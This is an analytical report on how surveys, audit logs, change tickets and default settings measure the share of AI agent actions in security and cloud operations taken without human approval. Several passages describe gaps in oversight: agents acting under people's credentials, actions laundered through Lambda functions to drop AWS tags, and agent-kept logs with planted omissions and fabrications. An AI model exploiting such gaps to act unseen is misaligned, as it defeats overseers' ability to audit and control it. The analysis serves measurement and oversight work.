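Torq's 72% is also not comparable with the 13% in Kohgadai's survey who allow medium-risk actions, because Torq asked about the severity of the incident and Kohgadai reports on the risk of the action. A low-severity alert may call for a risky action, such as locking the chief executive out of an account, and a severe infection may call for a safe one, such as isolating a spare laptop.

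*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) is the source with the least vendor influence, but it has no question about approval. It covers 444 people who work in security operations and a separate group of 69 senior executives. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, has run the survey for ten years. The security vendor Horizon3.ai sponsored the 2026 edition, but a SANS instructor wrote it. SANS has promised to release the de-identified answers and the analysis files, so outsiders could check the figures.

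Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have made them a defined part of their SOC's operations. The other 43% use them informally. An analyst who pastes a log entry into a chatbot counts as using AI, even though the chatbot can't take actions such as isolating a machine. Adoption rates, which are high in nearly every survey, are therefore a poor measure of how much authority the software has been given.

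### Why one survey gives 14% and another 43%

Darktrace and Kohgadai appear to ask the same question, but their results, 14% and 43%, are much too far apart for chance to explain. Part of the gap arises because Darktrace's figure is a share of all respondents, while Kohgadai's is a share of AI users. Only 40% of Kohgadai's 250 respondents run AI, so its 43% is about 17% of the full sample, which is close to Darktrace's figure.

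The match is partly luck, because respondents to the two surveys seem to mean different things by AI. In Darktrace's survey, 97% chose an answer in which AI at least makes recommendations, while in Kohgadai's, 40% run AI at all. Kohgadai's respondents were probably thinking of a product that investigates alerts, but many of Darktrace's may have counted any security tool that uses machine learning. Changing the base of the percentages doesn't remove that difference.

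The wording of the answers matters at least as much. A company might let AI quarantine email automatically but require approval before it disables an account. In Kohgadai's survey, that company belongs under automatic execution of low-risk actions. Darktrace's survey has no option specifically for companies that automate some actions and require approval for others. Its "High" answer mentions "some remediation actions", so the company technically fits, but a manager whose staff approve every account lockout may not want to call that high autonomy. "Medium", which involves human approval, also describes the company's most important actions. If 43 of 100 companies let AI take low-risk actions alone, and 29 of those 43 (an invented number) chose "Medium", only 14% would choose "High" in Darktrace's survey, even though the companies' practices were the same.

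*The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) did offer a mixed answer, and its results suggest that mixed arrangements are common. The report is from Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, and uses a survey by the research firm Y2 of 919 senior leaders responsible for AI agents at large companies. Of the respondents, 13% were building only autonomous agents, 23% only agents that people supervise, and 64% both. The question covered agents for every business purpose, including customer service, so the percentages don't carry over to a SOC. But if nearly two-thirds of respondents choose "both" when they can, a survey without that option will make many people choose an answer that is only partly accurate.

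Some of the gap may also exist because organizations handed over more authority between the two surveys. Darktrace's respondents answered in the autumn of 2025, and Kohgadai published in August 2026. The surveys are too different to show how much of the gap such a change may explain.

Kohgadai's question is better for counting organizations that let AI take at least some actions without human approval, because it covers automatic execution directly and separates actions by risk. But far fewer people received it.

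### Sampling error

If a sample is random, the usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. For the 30% of AI users who let AI execute only low-risk actions, p is 0.30 and n is about 100. The square root comes to 0.046 and the margin to 0.09, or 9 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 21% to 39%. The combined 43% has a margin of nearly 10 points. Darktrace's 14%, with 1,540 respondents, has a margin of less than 2.

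The finding that nobody grants full autonomy also doesn't rule out that a small share of SOCs do. If 3% of all AI-using SOCs granted it, a random sample of 100 would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

None of these samples was random, though. People who agree to answer a vendor's questions about AI may be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues, or angrier about it, and the formula can't correct for either. A larger sample doesn't fix this if everyone is recruited the same way. Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) draws on more than 1,300 responses about observability, the practice of monitoring how software behaves while it runs. Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, found its respondents through its own website, newsletters and social media, and at events, according to its *Observability Survey*. The responses therefore give a fairly precise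 picture of people who follow Grafana Labs, but not necessarily of practitioners in general.

Dynatrace's reported margin of error of 3.2 points understates the uncertainty by an unknown amount, because it assumes that the 919 respondents were chosen at random. The sample includes 150 people from the United States and 30 from Austria, a ratio that random selection among large companies worldwide would be very unlikely to produce. The round numbers for most countries also suggest that Y2 filled quotas.

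### Executives and analysts

In Darktrace's survey, 18% of CISOs reported high autonomy, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Only 8% of the sample (about 123 people) were operators, analysts or incident responders, and 29% (about 447) were senior executives. The role shares that Darktrace lists add up to 112%, so it may have counted some people twice. If those are the groups behind the two figures, the 9-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points even under random sampling, so the gap is probably real but could be quite small.

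The same table shows a wider but less discussed gap. Only 5% of CISOs said their AI just makes recommendations, compared with 27% of threat analysts. Leaders and analysts seem to disagree more about whether AI takes any action than about whether it acts without human approval.

Other surveys also found executives and managers more positive about AI than practitioners. Help Net Security's *One in three security teams trust AI to act autonomously* covers a 2025 survey from Exabeam, another security vendor, in which 38% of executives were willing to let AI act independently, but only 10% of analysts trusted it to. In the same survey, 71% of executives and 22% of analysts said AI had improved productivity. In site reliability engineering, Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* found that 60% of directors thought AI had reduced repetitive work, compared with 38% of staff who manage nobody. The pattern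 may have little to do with AI. Crowley found that 59% of security executives, but only 32% of practitioners, think management pays close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff.

Darktrace interprets the gap as a sign that leaders believe their organizations have the latest technology, while practitioners have a more realistic view. This is plausible, since a CISO may remember buying a product that can isolate laptops automatically, and an analyst may know that someone soon turned that feature off.

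But analysts can miss things too, and may underestimate how much runs without a person because they mainly see the cases that need one. If software isolates a laptop, removes the malware and reconnects the laptop without trouble, the case may never reach an analyst's queue. The CISOs and analysts may also work at different companies, and the CISOs' companies may have given the software more authority. To settle the question, a survey firm would have to question a CISO and an analyst at the same company, then check the product's settings.

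The mix of roles in a survey's sample affects its headline figure. About three-quarters of Darktrace's respondents were executives, managers or team leads, and Torq surveyed only leaders. If Darktrace had surveyed only analysts, its figure would have been 9%.

### Cloud operations teams

Pulumi, which sells tools for setting up cloud systems with code, published the clearest cloud survey, *State of Agentic Infrastructure 2026* (2026). In it, 510 engineers, most of them at software companies, answered the question "Do you let AI agents change production infrastructure?" Production means the live systems that customers use. Of these engineers, 19% said yes, autonomously, and 62% said yes, with approval. Another 9% allow it only outside production, and 10% don't allow it. This is close to this report's question, since changes to production are actions and the answers separate those that need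 approval from those that don't. However, the survey had no mixed answer for a team that lets agents restart a service but not delete a database.

Pulumi asked separately about AI that monitors systems. Of the respondents, 20% said it only raises alerts, 37% said it suggests fixes, 31% said it fixes problems with approval, and 12% called it fully autonomous. Yet 45% said they use AI monitoring for "auto-remediation". Unless the two questions went to very different groups, most of that remediation still needs a person. A survey answer of "auto-remediation" is therefore poor evidence that fixes are made without approval.

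Caylent, which helps companies build and run systems on Amazon's cloud, commissioned a survey of 200 senior leaders at North American organizations with at least 1,000 employees. *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reports that 59.5% of them say their organizations already run AI agents autonomously in production. That is about three times Pulumi's 19%, a gap far too large for sampling error to explain.

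The role gap probably accounts for some of the difference, and company size may too, but the questions also differ. An agent that answers customers' questions on a live website runs in production without changing any infrastructure, so its owner could answer yes to Caylent's question and no to Pulumi's. The 98% in the title is the share who would let agents make production changes under specific conditions. Caylent's announcement doesn't list the conditions, and almost anyone could think of some condition under which they would allow such changes. Caylent nevertheless takes the remaining 2% as a sign of "how close enterprises already are to full autonomy".

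In a Grafana Labs survey, 77% of respondents saw at least some value in AI that takes autonomous actions, but only 49% called it very valuable or critical. Skepticism was at 15%, compared with 4% to 5% for uses such as finding the cause of a fault. The survey asked how much respondents valued autonomous actions, not whether they allowed them, and respondents may want automatic fixes for years before they allow any.

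Only Dynatrace reports a figure that looks like a share of decisions, stating that a human currently verifies 69% of agentic AI decisions. The figure is most likely the share of companies where people do some kind of checking, so the remaining 31% is not a useful estimate of decisions made without human approval. On the same page, Dynatrace writes that humans validate decisions "for more than two-thirds of respondents". It also lists logs and checks for drift (a gradual change in a model's behavior) among the methods, and those can come long after a decision takes effect. Only 47% of respondents named human review of the agents' output as one of their checks.

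Even a clearly worded question about shares may not get a reliable answer, because few people keep count. Pulumi asked how much infrastructure work agents do, and 45% of respondents said half or more. The same survey report later presents those answers as the share of infrastructure code that AI generates. Only 29% of respondents use AI to write infrastructure code at all, so 45% can't be getting half or more of their code from it. The answers make more sense as estimates of work in general, including code review, which 70% give to AI. Since Pulumi mixed up two meanings of its own question, some respondents probably did too.

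### AI or older automation

Respondents can answer most of these questions accurately only if they know which of their tools use AI. Darktrace, which sells AI, suggests that some respondents may be misidentifying types of AI. In its survey, 42% said their security tools include generative adversarial networks, a technique in which two neural networks train against each other, best known for producing artificial images. Darktrace adds that executives and managers, who reported above-average use of every type of AI, may be more susceptible to "AI-washing", of which agent washing is one form.

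This confusion can bias the result in either direction. A manager who counts an old rule-based playbook as AI will report more AI autonomy than there is. Other respondents may leave out AI that has acted alone for years. In the same survey, 67% said their tools use supervised machine learning, which has been part of malware scanners for over a decade. If all of those respondents had counted the files that their scanners quarantine, far more than 14% should have said that AI can act independently. Most were probably thinking of newer products. As an estimate of the share of organizations where any software acts without approval, 14% would be far too low.

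The figure is much higher when the question covers automation in general. In Dynatrace's *The State of SRE and Platform Engineering* (2026), 64% of respondents say that most or all of their IT operations processes are fully automated. Some of that automation may use AI, but a script that restarts a program whenever it crashes would also count. Dynatrace (2026) also reports that half of site reliability engineers use AI for automated incident response, but doesn't state whether a person approves the response. The three questions cover different software, so both figures are compatible with Pulumi's 12% for fully autonomous monitoring.

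### How sponsors retell the answers

The sponsors rarely seem to get the numbers wrong, but their descriptions of them can mislead. In an August 2026 article, Darktrace subtracted the 14% from 100% and wrote that 86% "do not allow AI to take even small remediation actions without human oversight". The 86% includes the 2% whose AI plays no role and the 1% who weren't sure. The survey's answer options also didn't mention small actions, and a company that automates only small ones may well have chosen "Medium". Darktrace, which sells software that can act without human confirmation, goes on to argue that waiting for confirmation creates backlogs and that taking the person out of the loop can "buy back valuable time".

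Torq attributes the gap between 97% confidence and 35% use to other companies' tools, which it says don't let teams set limits on autonomy. That may be right, but leaders may also express confidence in AI in a survey and become more careful when they have to authorize its use. Of the same leaders, 92% named at least one thing that reduces their trust.

By contrast, Pulumi, whose own agent waits for approval before changing production, concludes that "almost every change still needs manual approval". But the survey counted engineers rather than changes. Among engineers whose agents are allowed to change production, nearly a quarter (19 of 81) let them do so autonomously, and those agents could be making most of the changes.

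*A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* (Robbins, 2026) summarizes a separate SANS survey about AI for Swimlane, a security automation vendor. It reports that 63% of respondents see significant shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats, and infers that "only 37% say they actually trust AI." This doesn't follow, because someone can trust a tool with known shortcomings, and someone who reported no shortcomings may never have used the tool. The guide also gives 39% as the adoption rate for automated incident response and treats it as a measure of trust, but the figure doesn't show whether anyone approves the responses.

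In each case, the exact question and the full list of answers were more informative than the sponsor's summary. Darktrace and Pulumi publish both, which makes their surveys more useful than Caylent's.

### What surveys are good for

Surveys can capture why companies want a person to approve an isolation, which logs don't show. In Darktrace's survey, 74% of respondents said they are limiting AI's autonomy in the SOC until it can explain its output better. But 89% said they already have good visibility into its reasoning, so the stated concern about explainability may partly reflect a more general unease. Among Kohgadai's respondents, the most common barrier was privacy and the use of their data to train models, at 44%, followed by unexplained reasoning at 41% and accuracy at 32%. Making AI more accurate would not by itself address the two most common barriers.

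Lack of trust isn't the whole explanation either. In Pulumi's survey, 63% of engineers say they trust agents to make production changes, but only 19% let them do so autonomously, so at least 44% trust agents but haven't given them that permission. One possible reason is a limited ability to set clear rules for when an agent may act alone and when it needs approval, which was the technical barrier Dynatrace's respondents named most often (45%). A company that can't yet write down the exceptions might require approval for everything.

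Surveys can also show change if the question stays the same. Grafana Labs found that the share of respondents monitoring their own AI applications in production rose from 5% in 2025 to 14% in 2026, though it called this probably the least reliable figure in its survey because the field moves so fast. Darktrace has run its survey every year since 2024 and Prophet Security has run two, so either could track autonomy over time by repeating one question word for word.

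Plans are a poor substitute for such a record. In the SANS survey, 24% of respondents have a cloud-based SOC and 34% expect to have one within 12 months, but Crowley notes that for three years more people have planned this move than have made it. Catchpoint's finding that 38% of respondents plan to adopt AI agents within a year probably also overstates how many will.

The share of AI users who allow automatic actions can also change from year to year because of sampling error or because more organizations adopt AI. With 100 AI users in each year's sample, a rise from 30% to 40% would be within the margin of error for the difference, which is about 13 points. To illustrate the effect of adoption with hypothetical numbers, suppose 43 of 100 AI users allow automatic actions this year. Next year they all keep their settings, and 50 new, more cautious organizations join them, 10 of which allow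 automatic actions. The share falls from 43% to 35%, although the number of organizations allowing automatic actions rises from 43 to 53.

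## What audit records, change logs and default settings show

Survey respondents can only estimate what their software does without approval, but the software leaves audit records that can be counted. Calculating the unapproved share from these records would require a complete list of actions, a way to tell whether a person, rule or agent took each one, and approvals linked to specific actions. None of the logs below provides all three, although some come close.

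### Who writes the record

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. For one email in March, the agent's log records a user's confirmation in the chat interface. But the firm's policy requires a permission from a separate server, and that server's log has none covering the email. If that log is complete, sending the email broke the policy.

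In estimating the unapproved share, the confirmation might still count as human approval, since the user may have looked at the email and decided to send it. But the agent's own software wrote the only evidence that anyone did so.

Making a log harder to alter doesn't solve this. Yue Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain, which exposes later edits to a log, flagged none of them. It can't detect an entry that the software never wrote. A log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

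Actions missing from the log can change the estimated share a lot. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 40 of them without approval, and 20 of those 40 are not logged. The log then shows 20 unapproved actions out of 80, or 25%, when the true share is 40%.

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft documents nine types of log event for Azure SRE Agent. Four of them matter here.

| Event | What it records | What it shows about approval |
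|---|---|---|
| AgentToolExecution | Each tool call, with its inputs and result | Nothing |
| AgentAzCliExecution | Azure commands the agent ran | Nothing |
| ApprovalDecision | A person's approval or rejection of a proposed action | That somebody decided |
| IncidentActivitySnapshot | An incident's severity, status and outcome | Whether the agent handled the incident in "autonomous" or "review" mode |

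The tool calls and Azure commands include reads, so an analyst has to separate those out before counting actions. This is fairly easy for Azure commands, because reads, such as listing virtual machines, use different commands from writes, such as restarting a web app. The agent runs read commands immediately, but in Review mode Microsoft requires it to propose write commands and wait for approval.

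Matching approvals to commands is harder. Microsoft describes the fields of its tool and incident events but lists none specific to approval decisions, so the documentation doesn't show whether an approval entry names the approver or the command. Every event carries identifiers for its conversation and request, which may be enough if the agent proposes one restart and a person approves it. But if the agent proposes three restarts in one conversation and the person approves two, an analyst may have to guess from the timestamps which two were approved.

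The "autonomous" or "review" label applies to a whole incident, so it does not reliably show which actions were taken without approval. An agent in autonomous mode may only read some logs and take no action. Even in autonomous mode, if the agent lacks the permissions for a change, Microsoft has it ask someone for temporary access, so the change goes ahead only if that person agrees.

The incident record also has separate true-or-false fields for whether the agent mitigated an incident and whether it helped investigate it, so Microsoft could probably say which of the two its published incident totals count.

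### Datadog

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring cloud systems, comes closer to labeling each action by approval. According to its *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization*, the audit log labels an agent's action "interactive" if a user was present and approved it, and "autonomous" if the agent acted on a system trigger with no user involved. Among actions with these labels, the unapproved share should be the autonomous fraction.

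However, the mode labels may depend more on the product than on whether a person decided on the action. Actions from the main page of Bits Chat, Datadog's chat assistant, run in interactive mode, and the log names the user who requested them. Actions by Bits Security Analyst run in autonomous mode. If a user asks the chat assistant to clean up old alert rules and it deletes twelve, the user requested the work but may not have decided on each deletion. The guide doesn't explain whether the assistant shows the user each action before taking it.

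Many agent actions have no label. Datadog doesn't yet label some tool calls by Bits SRE, its agent for operations faults, or actions from the chat assistant's smaller inline panel. Agents that customers make with Datadog's Bits Agent Builder have no labels either. The log can't distinguish agents that customers or other companies built from ordinary use of an access key. If a company mostly runs its own agents, a search for labeled actions might return almost nothing, even if those agents do a lot.

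When a Datadog agent acts for a user, the agent's details fill the field that normally holds the user's, and the user's details move to a "delegator" field. Counting a person's actions would therefore miss whatever an agent did for them, unless the search covers both fields.

### Tags on calls to AWS

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tags each request that an agent sends through an MCP server run by AWS when the server passes it on. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in a standard format called the Model Context Protocol, and agents often use one to reach other software. One tag shows that the request came through an AWS-run MCP server, and another names the server. AWS adds the tags itself, so an agent can't fake them. One of these servers can call over 15,000 AWS operations, so the tags could cover a large part of what an agent does in a company's cloud.

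The tags don't show whether a person approved an action. AWS's sample entry for a call to its MCP server includes the caller's identity, the tool, the exact request, a session identifier and whether the call was read-only. The read-only field would help an analyst separate reads from actions, but the sample has no field for an approver. If a coding assistant asked its user before deleting a file, only the assistant's own records might show that.

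AWS doesn't automatically tag requests from MCP servers that companies run themselves. An engineer has to change the server's code so that it attaches tags when it obtains credentials. The tags are only as reliable as that code, so an auditor would have to check each server before treating an untagged request as one made by a person.

Many coding assistants can also avoid MCP servers by running commands directly on a developer's computer. If an assistant deletes one stored file through AWS's MCP server and another by running a command, only the first deletion has the tag.

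Some tagged requests may never reach the log. AWS classifies the requests that its MCP servers pass on as "data events", which its logging service, CloudTrail, records only if the customer has turned on data-event logging. A customer who hasn't may have a good record of people's actions but a very poor one of agents' actions.

In *AWS marked the agent traffic*, Pico reports another gap in AWS's tags. For example, an agent might use AWS's MCP server to start a cleanup function, a small program that the customer has stored in AWS's Lambda service. If the function then deletes a file, the request to start the function has the tag but the deletion doesn't, because the function runs under its own identity. Pico promotes AgentLair, a product for tracking agents, and so has a reason to find fault with AWS's tags.

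AWS's documentation supports the report, however. *Forward access sessions* (2025) explains that one AWS service can pass the original caller's identity to another when it makes a request for that caller. AWS defines the MCP tag as a mark on requests of this kind, and says a closely related tag is absent when a service uses its own role, as a Lambda function does. None of these pages discusses an agent that starts a function, but the MCP tag almost certainly disappears in that case.

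In the log, the deletion would then look like ordinary automation, although the agent chose to run the function.

### Entra and Defender

Microsoft has added a field called agentType to the audit log of Entra, its service for managing accounts and sign-ins. The field shows whether an identity in an entry belongs to an agent. One value marks a running agent, another marks a user account that belongs to an agent, and "notAgentic" covers ordinary people, applications and service accounts (accounts used by software). An agent that runs on an ordinary service account would therefore probably appear as notAgentic. The field doesn't show whether anyone approved the change.

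The field appears for the target of a change as well as for whoever made it. When an administrator registers a new agent, the entry contains an agent value even though a person made the change, so an analyst who counts every entry with an agent value will include some people's actions. An analyst can also miss agents' actions, because a program that retrieves the log through Microsoft's programming interface receives the value for an agent's user account only if it sends a specific header.

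The most useful record of security actions may be an older one, kept in Microsoft's Defender security software. Microsoft's *The Action center* describes a page there that lists actions awaiting approval under one tab and completed actions under another. The completed list covers actions that analysts approved, actions that software took automatically, and files that the antivirus program dealt with. Customers can export this list as a spreadsheet.

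The "Action source" column has values such as "Manual device action" and "Automated device action". It shows where an action came from, which isn't quite the same as whether a person approved it. For example, if an automated investigation proposes to quarantine a file and an analyst approves, the action came from software but had per-action approval. Microsoft's descriptions don't make clear which value it would get. The value "Live response action" covers actions sent through a programming interface, and those could come from an analyst's script, another company's playbook or an AI agent.

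Analysts can also select several pending actions of the same type and approve them together, so fifty approvals may have taken one click.

### Agents that look like people

All of these labels fail if an agent uses a person's credentials, such as a password or access key. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that every later log will then show the person instead of the agent. AWS warns that developers often run coding assistants with their own administrator credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also describes the problem as common and recommends credentials that name both the user and the agent.

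When agents use people's credentials, the unapproved share usually looks too low. If an agent restarts a server under a person's name without asking, an analyst will assume the person did it by hand and count the restart as approved.

When agents pass work to each other, logs can instead lead to an undercount of human approvals. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent gives a task to another, which calls an outside service. The log shows the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task. If a person had approved that exact call when talking to the first agent, the call could still look unapproved.

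*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The paper infers that accountability may be missing in about three-quarters of deployments. That inference is too strong, because the 28% excludes an organization that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments. Tracing an action to a sponsor also doesn't show that the sponsor approved it.

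### Approved tickets that nobody reviewed

Many companies open a change ticket before they alter a live system. A status of "approved" on the ticket may not mean that anyone made a new decision about that change. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, includes the "standard change", for example, which the software company BMC describes as low-risk and pre-authorized, so that staff can carry it out "without needing additional authorization".

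A standard change is therefore a standing approval. Someone decides once that restarting a certain kind of server is safe, and every later restart gets a ticket without a new review. AWS also used server restarts as its example when it added automatic approval to its Change Manager product. It wrote in *Now enable auto-approval of change requests and expedite changes* (2021) that this works by "eliminating the approval step". AWS's *Working with Change Manager* states that the product closed to new customers in November 2025, but existing customers can still use it.

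The word "approved" in a ticket doesn't have to come from a person, because ticketing software can fill it in automatically. Atlassian's *Auto-approve standard changes* describes a rule for Jira, the company's ticketing software, that moves requests of the "Standard" type past the review stage. The rule's name ends in "move request to approved". A script in a ServiceNow forum thread, *To configure a standard change template that is already approved*, sets the approval field to "approved" while creating the ticket. The thread doesn't show how many companies do this.

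Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university guide to the process, says that staff authorize an emergency change faster than usual before making it, then document and fully review it afterward. An analyst therefore needs the time of the approval, not just the date of the final review. The guide also lists automated testing as one way to authorize normal changes. If a program passes its tests and goes live with no other check, nobody has approved that release, even though its ticket isn't for a standard change.

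Suppose a company has 1,000 completed tickets, each covering one action and marked "approved". People reviewed 300 of them, and the other 700 were standard changes that went ahead without individual review. The share of actions taken without human approval is then 70%, but a report based on the status field would put it at zero.

The gap may grow as companies move to the cloud. AWS's *Change and release management*, now kept only for historical reference, advised customers to widen the definition of a standard change so that approvals wouldn't delay frequent small releases. It said standard changes "should become the new normal". This is sensible because reviewers who don't have to look at every patch have more time for risky changes. But following the advice would have raised a company's unapproved share even if it used no AI.

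### Default settings

Vendors publish their default settings, so outsiders can check them more easily than logs. Like an autonomy level, a default shows what software may do, but not how often it does so. It also doesn't show how many customers kept the setting.

Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two defaults for Azure SRE Agent. The agent as a whole starts in Review mode, but scheduled tasks and incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle certain incidents, default to Autonomous. The setting for the whole agent applies only when a plan or task has no mode of its own. A manager could therefore open the main settings page, see "Review", and tell a survey firm that people approve the agent's actions, while every incident plan runs without approval.

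Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts. But an engineer who creates a plan for production incidents without changing the default gets Autonomous mode.

In Review mode, the agent asks for approval only before operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting a web app. It doesn't ask before it sends an email, posts in Teams or queries an outside data source. Customers can add rules that allow, deny or require approval for individual tools. These rules override the mode, so an agent in Autonomous mode may still ask before using a particular tool.

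These defaults used to be stricter. In August 2025, Microsoft (2025) promoted the agent with the phrase "Read-only permissions + approvals = safe by default", and wrote in early documentation that any action on a user's behalf required approval. According to an earlier version of the page on run modes, incident plans defaulted to Review, and the setting for the whole agent was a ceiling, so no plan could run autonomously until somebody raised that setting. New incident plans no longer behave as that version describes.

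The earlier version also included a rare statement about what customers do. It said most teams left the whole agent in Review mode and switched individual triggers to Autonomous for trusted cases. But according to the same page, the ceiling made that impossible, so the statement can't be right as written and isn't useful evidence of how customers used the agent.

The new default will increase the number of unapproved actions only if customers keep it, give the agent permission to make changes, and have incidents that call for a change. All three are likely at some companies, but we can't tell how many from the setting alone.

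Microsoft made a similar change to Defender for Endpoint, its security software for computers, before the current AI agents existed. The software investigates alerts automatically and can then remove what it classifies as malicious. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* says that customers who joined before August 16, 2020 had to approve actions on all files by default, while those who joined on or after that date got full automation unless they had already divided their computers into groups with their own settings.

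*Automation defaults are changing* (israelcohen, 2021), a January post by a Microsoft employee, announced that existing customers who tested early features would move to full automation that February. The post describes actions under full automation as "approved automatically". Software assigns the "approved" status, as it does with a standard change ticket.

Microsoft defended the change by reporting that customers with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those with lower levels. Those customers may have differed in other ways, such as having more computers or more infections, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. But waiting for approval can leave a file in place, because Defender treats a pending action as rejected if nobody approves it within seven days.

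Defender for Business, the version for smaller companies, is the only case here in which a setting is strong evidence of how a product is used. Microsoft fixes its automation level at full and customers can't change it, so its automated investigations remove malicious files without approval for each action. An outsider would still need counts of those removals and of the actions that staff take by hand to calculate a company's overall share of actions taken without approval.

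### Calculating limits from an incomplete log

A company with incomplete logs can still calculate the lowest and highest possible share of actions taken without human approval. Suppose its logs show 10,000 changes in a month (all numbers in this example are invented).

| Identity in the log | Changes | What the log shows about approval |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6,000 | A person made the change |
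| Tagged agents | 2,500 | 1,500 have a matching approval and 1,000 don't |
| Unlabeled service accounts | 1,500 | Nothing |

The 1,000 tagged changes without a matching approval give the lower limit, which is 10% of all changes. The service accounts may belong to agents or to old scripts. If agents made all 1,500 of those changes and nobody approved any of them, agents made 2,500 changes without approval, or 25%. In general:

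lower limit = (T − M) / N

upper limit = (T − M + S) / N

N is the number of changes, T is the number tagged as made by an agent, M is the number of tagged changes with a matching approval, and S is the number of changes from unlabeled service accounts.

The gap between 10% and 25% comes from not knowing what the service accounts do, not from sampling error, so another month of the same logs wouldn't narrow it. If a nightly patching script turned out to have made 1,200 of the 1,500 changes, the upper limit would fall to 13%.

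The unapproved share for all software together may be easier to estimate. If nobody approved the service accounts' changes, the company's share is 25%, whether agents or scripts made those changes. The company still would not know how much of that 25% to attribute to AI.

Of the agents' 2,500 tagged changes, 1,000 (40%) ran without a matching approval. If agents also made all 1,500 of the service accounts' changes, the share would be between 25% (1,000 of 4,000, if people approved all 1,500) and 62.5% (2,500 of 4,000, if they approved none).

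These limits hold only if the labels and approvals are right. If agents used people's credentials to make 600 of the 6,000 changes in the first row without approval, the limits for agents' share of all changes would rise from 10% and 25% to 16% and 31%. If agents made all 6,000 this way, the upper limit would be 85%. That is very unlikely, but a company that doesn't know how often agents use people's credentials can't rule it out from the log alone.

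A rule, rather than a person, may also have given some of the 1,500 matching approvals. If 400 of them are standard change tickets that a rule approved, the original limits become 14% and 29%. But an engineer may have approved some changes by phone or in a chat that the company doesn't log. If that happened for 300 of the 1,000 tagged changes without a match, the original lower limit drops to 7%.

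Missing entries are harder to correct because the log doesn't show that they're missing. If agents made another 500 changes without approval and the company hadn't switched on logging for them, the true total is 10,500 and the limits are about 14% and 29%. To find those 500, the company would have to compare the log with a record from another system, such as each server's own list of restart times.

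## Studies that calculated shares from operating records

Outsiders can rarely count the actions in a company's logs, so most studies of real activity come from people who work at the company. The largest such study of AI agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Thousands of customers build their own agents on Anthropic's Claude models, and the study uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that these agents made through the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026.

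About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer.

The first figure leaves 27%, or about 270,000 calls, with no visible human involvement. This is different from the share of AI agent actions taken without human approval.

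### How a model classified a million calls

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading customers' traffic, so they had Claude read it. For each call, Claude saw the developer's instructions to the agent and the conversation so far, and estimated whether a person was involved, how complex the task was, and how much harm a mistake could do. The researchers checked its labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but sometimes wrong when it found some, because a transcript can contain a person's words without that person directing the agent. For example, every transcript from an agent that screens website comments includes something a person wrote.

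The errors mostly overstate human involvement, so Anthropic treats its estimates as upper bounds. If, hypothetically, one in ten of the "human" labels behind the 73% figure were wrong, the true share would be about 66%, and 34% of the calls would have had nobody involved. A footnote gives a higher upper bound of 80% for direct human oversight, presumably because it includes agents whose only safeguard is a restricted permission.

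The bound isn't strict, though, because Claude had access only to what passed through the interface. If an agent files a change request and an engineer approves it in a separate ticketing system, the call looks as if nobody was involved, even though the change waited for the engineer's approval.

Involvement also requires less than per-action approval, since a user who requests a task may not have decided on each action in it. For that reason alone, the share of calls without per-action approval is probably well above 27%.

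Counting reads along with actions could make the share of unapproved actions look higher or lower than it is. In another invented example, 900 of 1,000 calls are reads and 100 are actions, and 270 calls show no human involvement. Those 270 could all be reads, which would mean a person was involved in every action, or they could include all 100 actions, which would mean nobody was involved in any. Anthropic's headline figures don't separate reads from actions, so they can't rule out either case.

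The 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. It is of little use for understanding cloud or security work, where many of the actions people worry about can be undone. For example, an administrator can reconnect an isolated laptop or re-enable an account. Some of the 8,000 may also have been simulations, which Anthropic can't distinguish from real transactions.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Two of the groups look like cloud operations. Routine checks of system health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while deploying fixes to live web applications scored 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. So agents that monitored systems seem to have worked more independently than agents that changed them. The scores are useful only for comparing groups.

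### Half the sample is software engineering

Software engineering accounts for nearly 50% of the calls, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. The rate of human involvement in security operations therefore can't be inferred from the overall rate of 73%. If security operations made up 2% of the sample and people were involved in only 20% of those calls, involvement in the other calls would have to be 74.1% to produce the overall rate. If people were involved in 95% of the security calls, involvement in the other calls would have to be 72.6%.

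Security teams may also behave differently from software developers because, as Anthropic points out, software is unusually easy to check after the fact. A developer can let an agent edit files for an hour, run the tests, and discard the result if it's bad. But when an agent disables the wrong person's account, that person is locked out immediately.

Anthropic sampled tool calls rather than customers, so an agent that makes 500 calls has 500 times the weight of an agent that makes one. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, and it would distort a study of how many companies use agents. It is an advantage when estimating a share of actions, because busy agents should count for more, and the surveys of security teams can't weight them that way.

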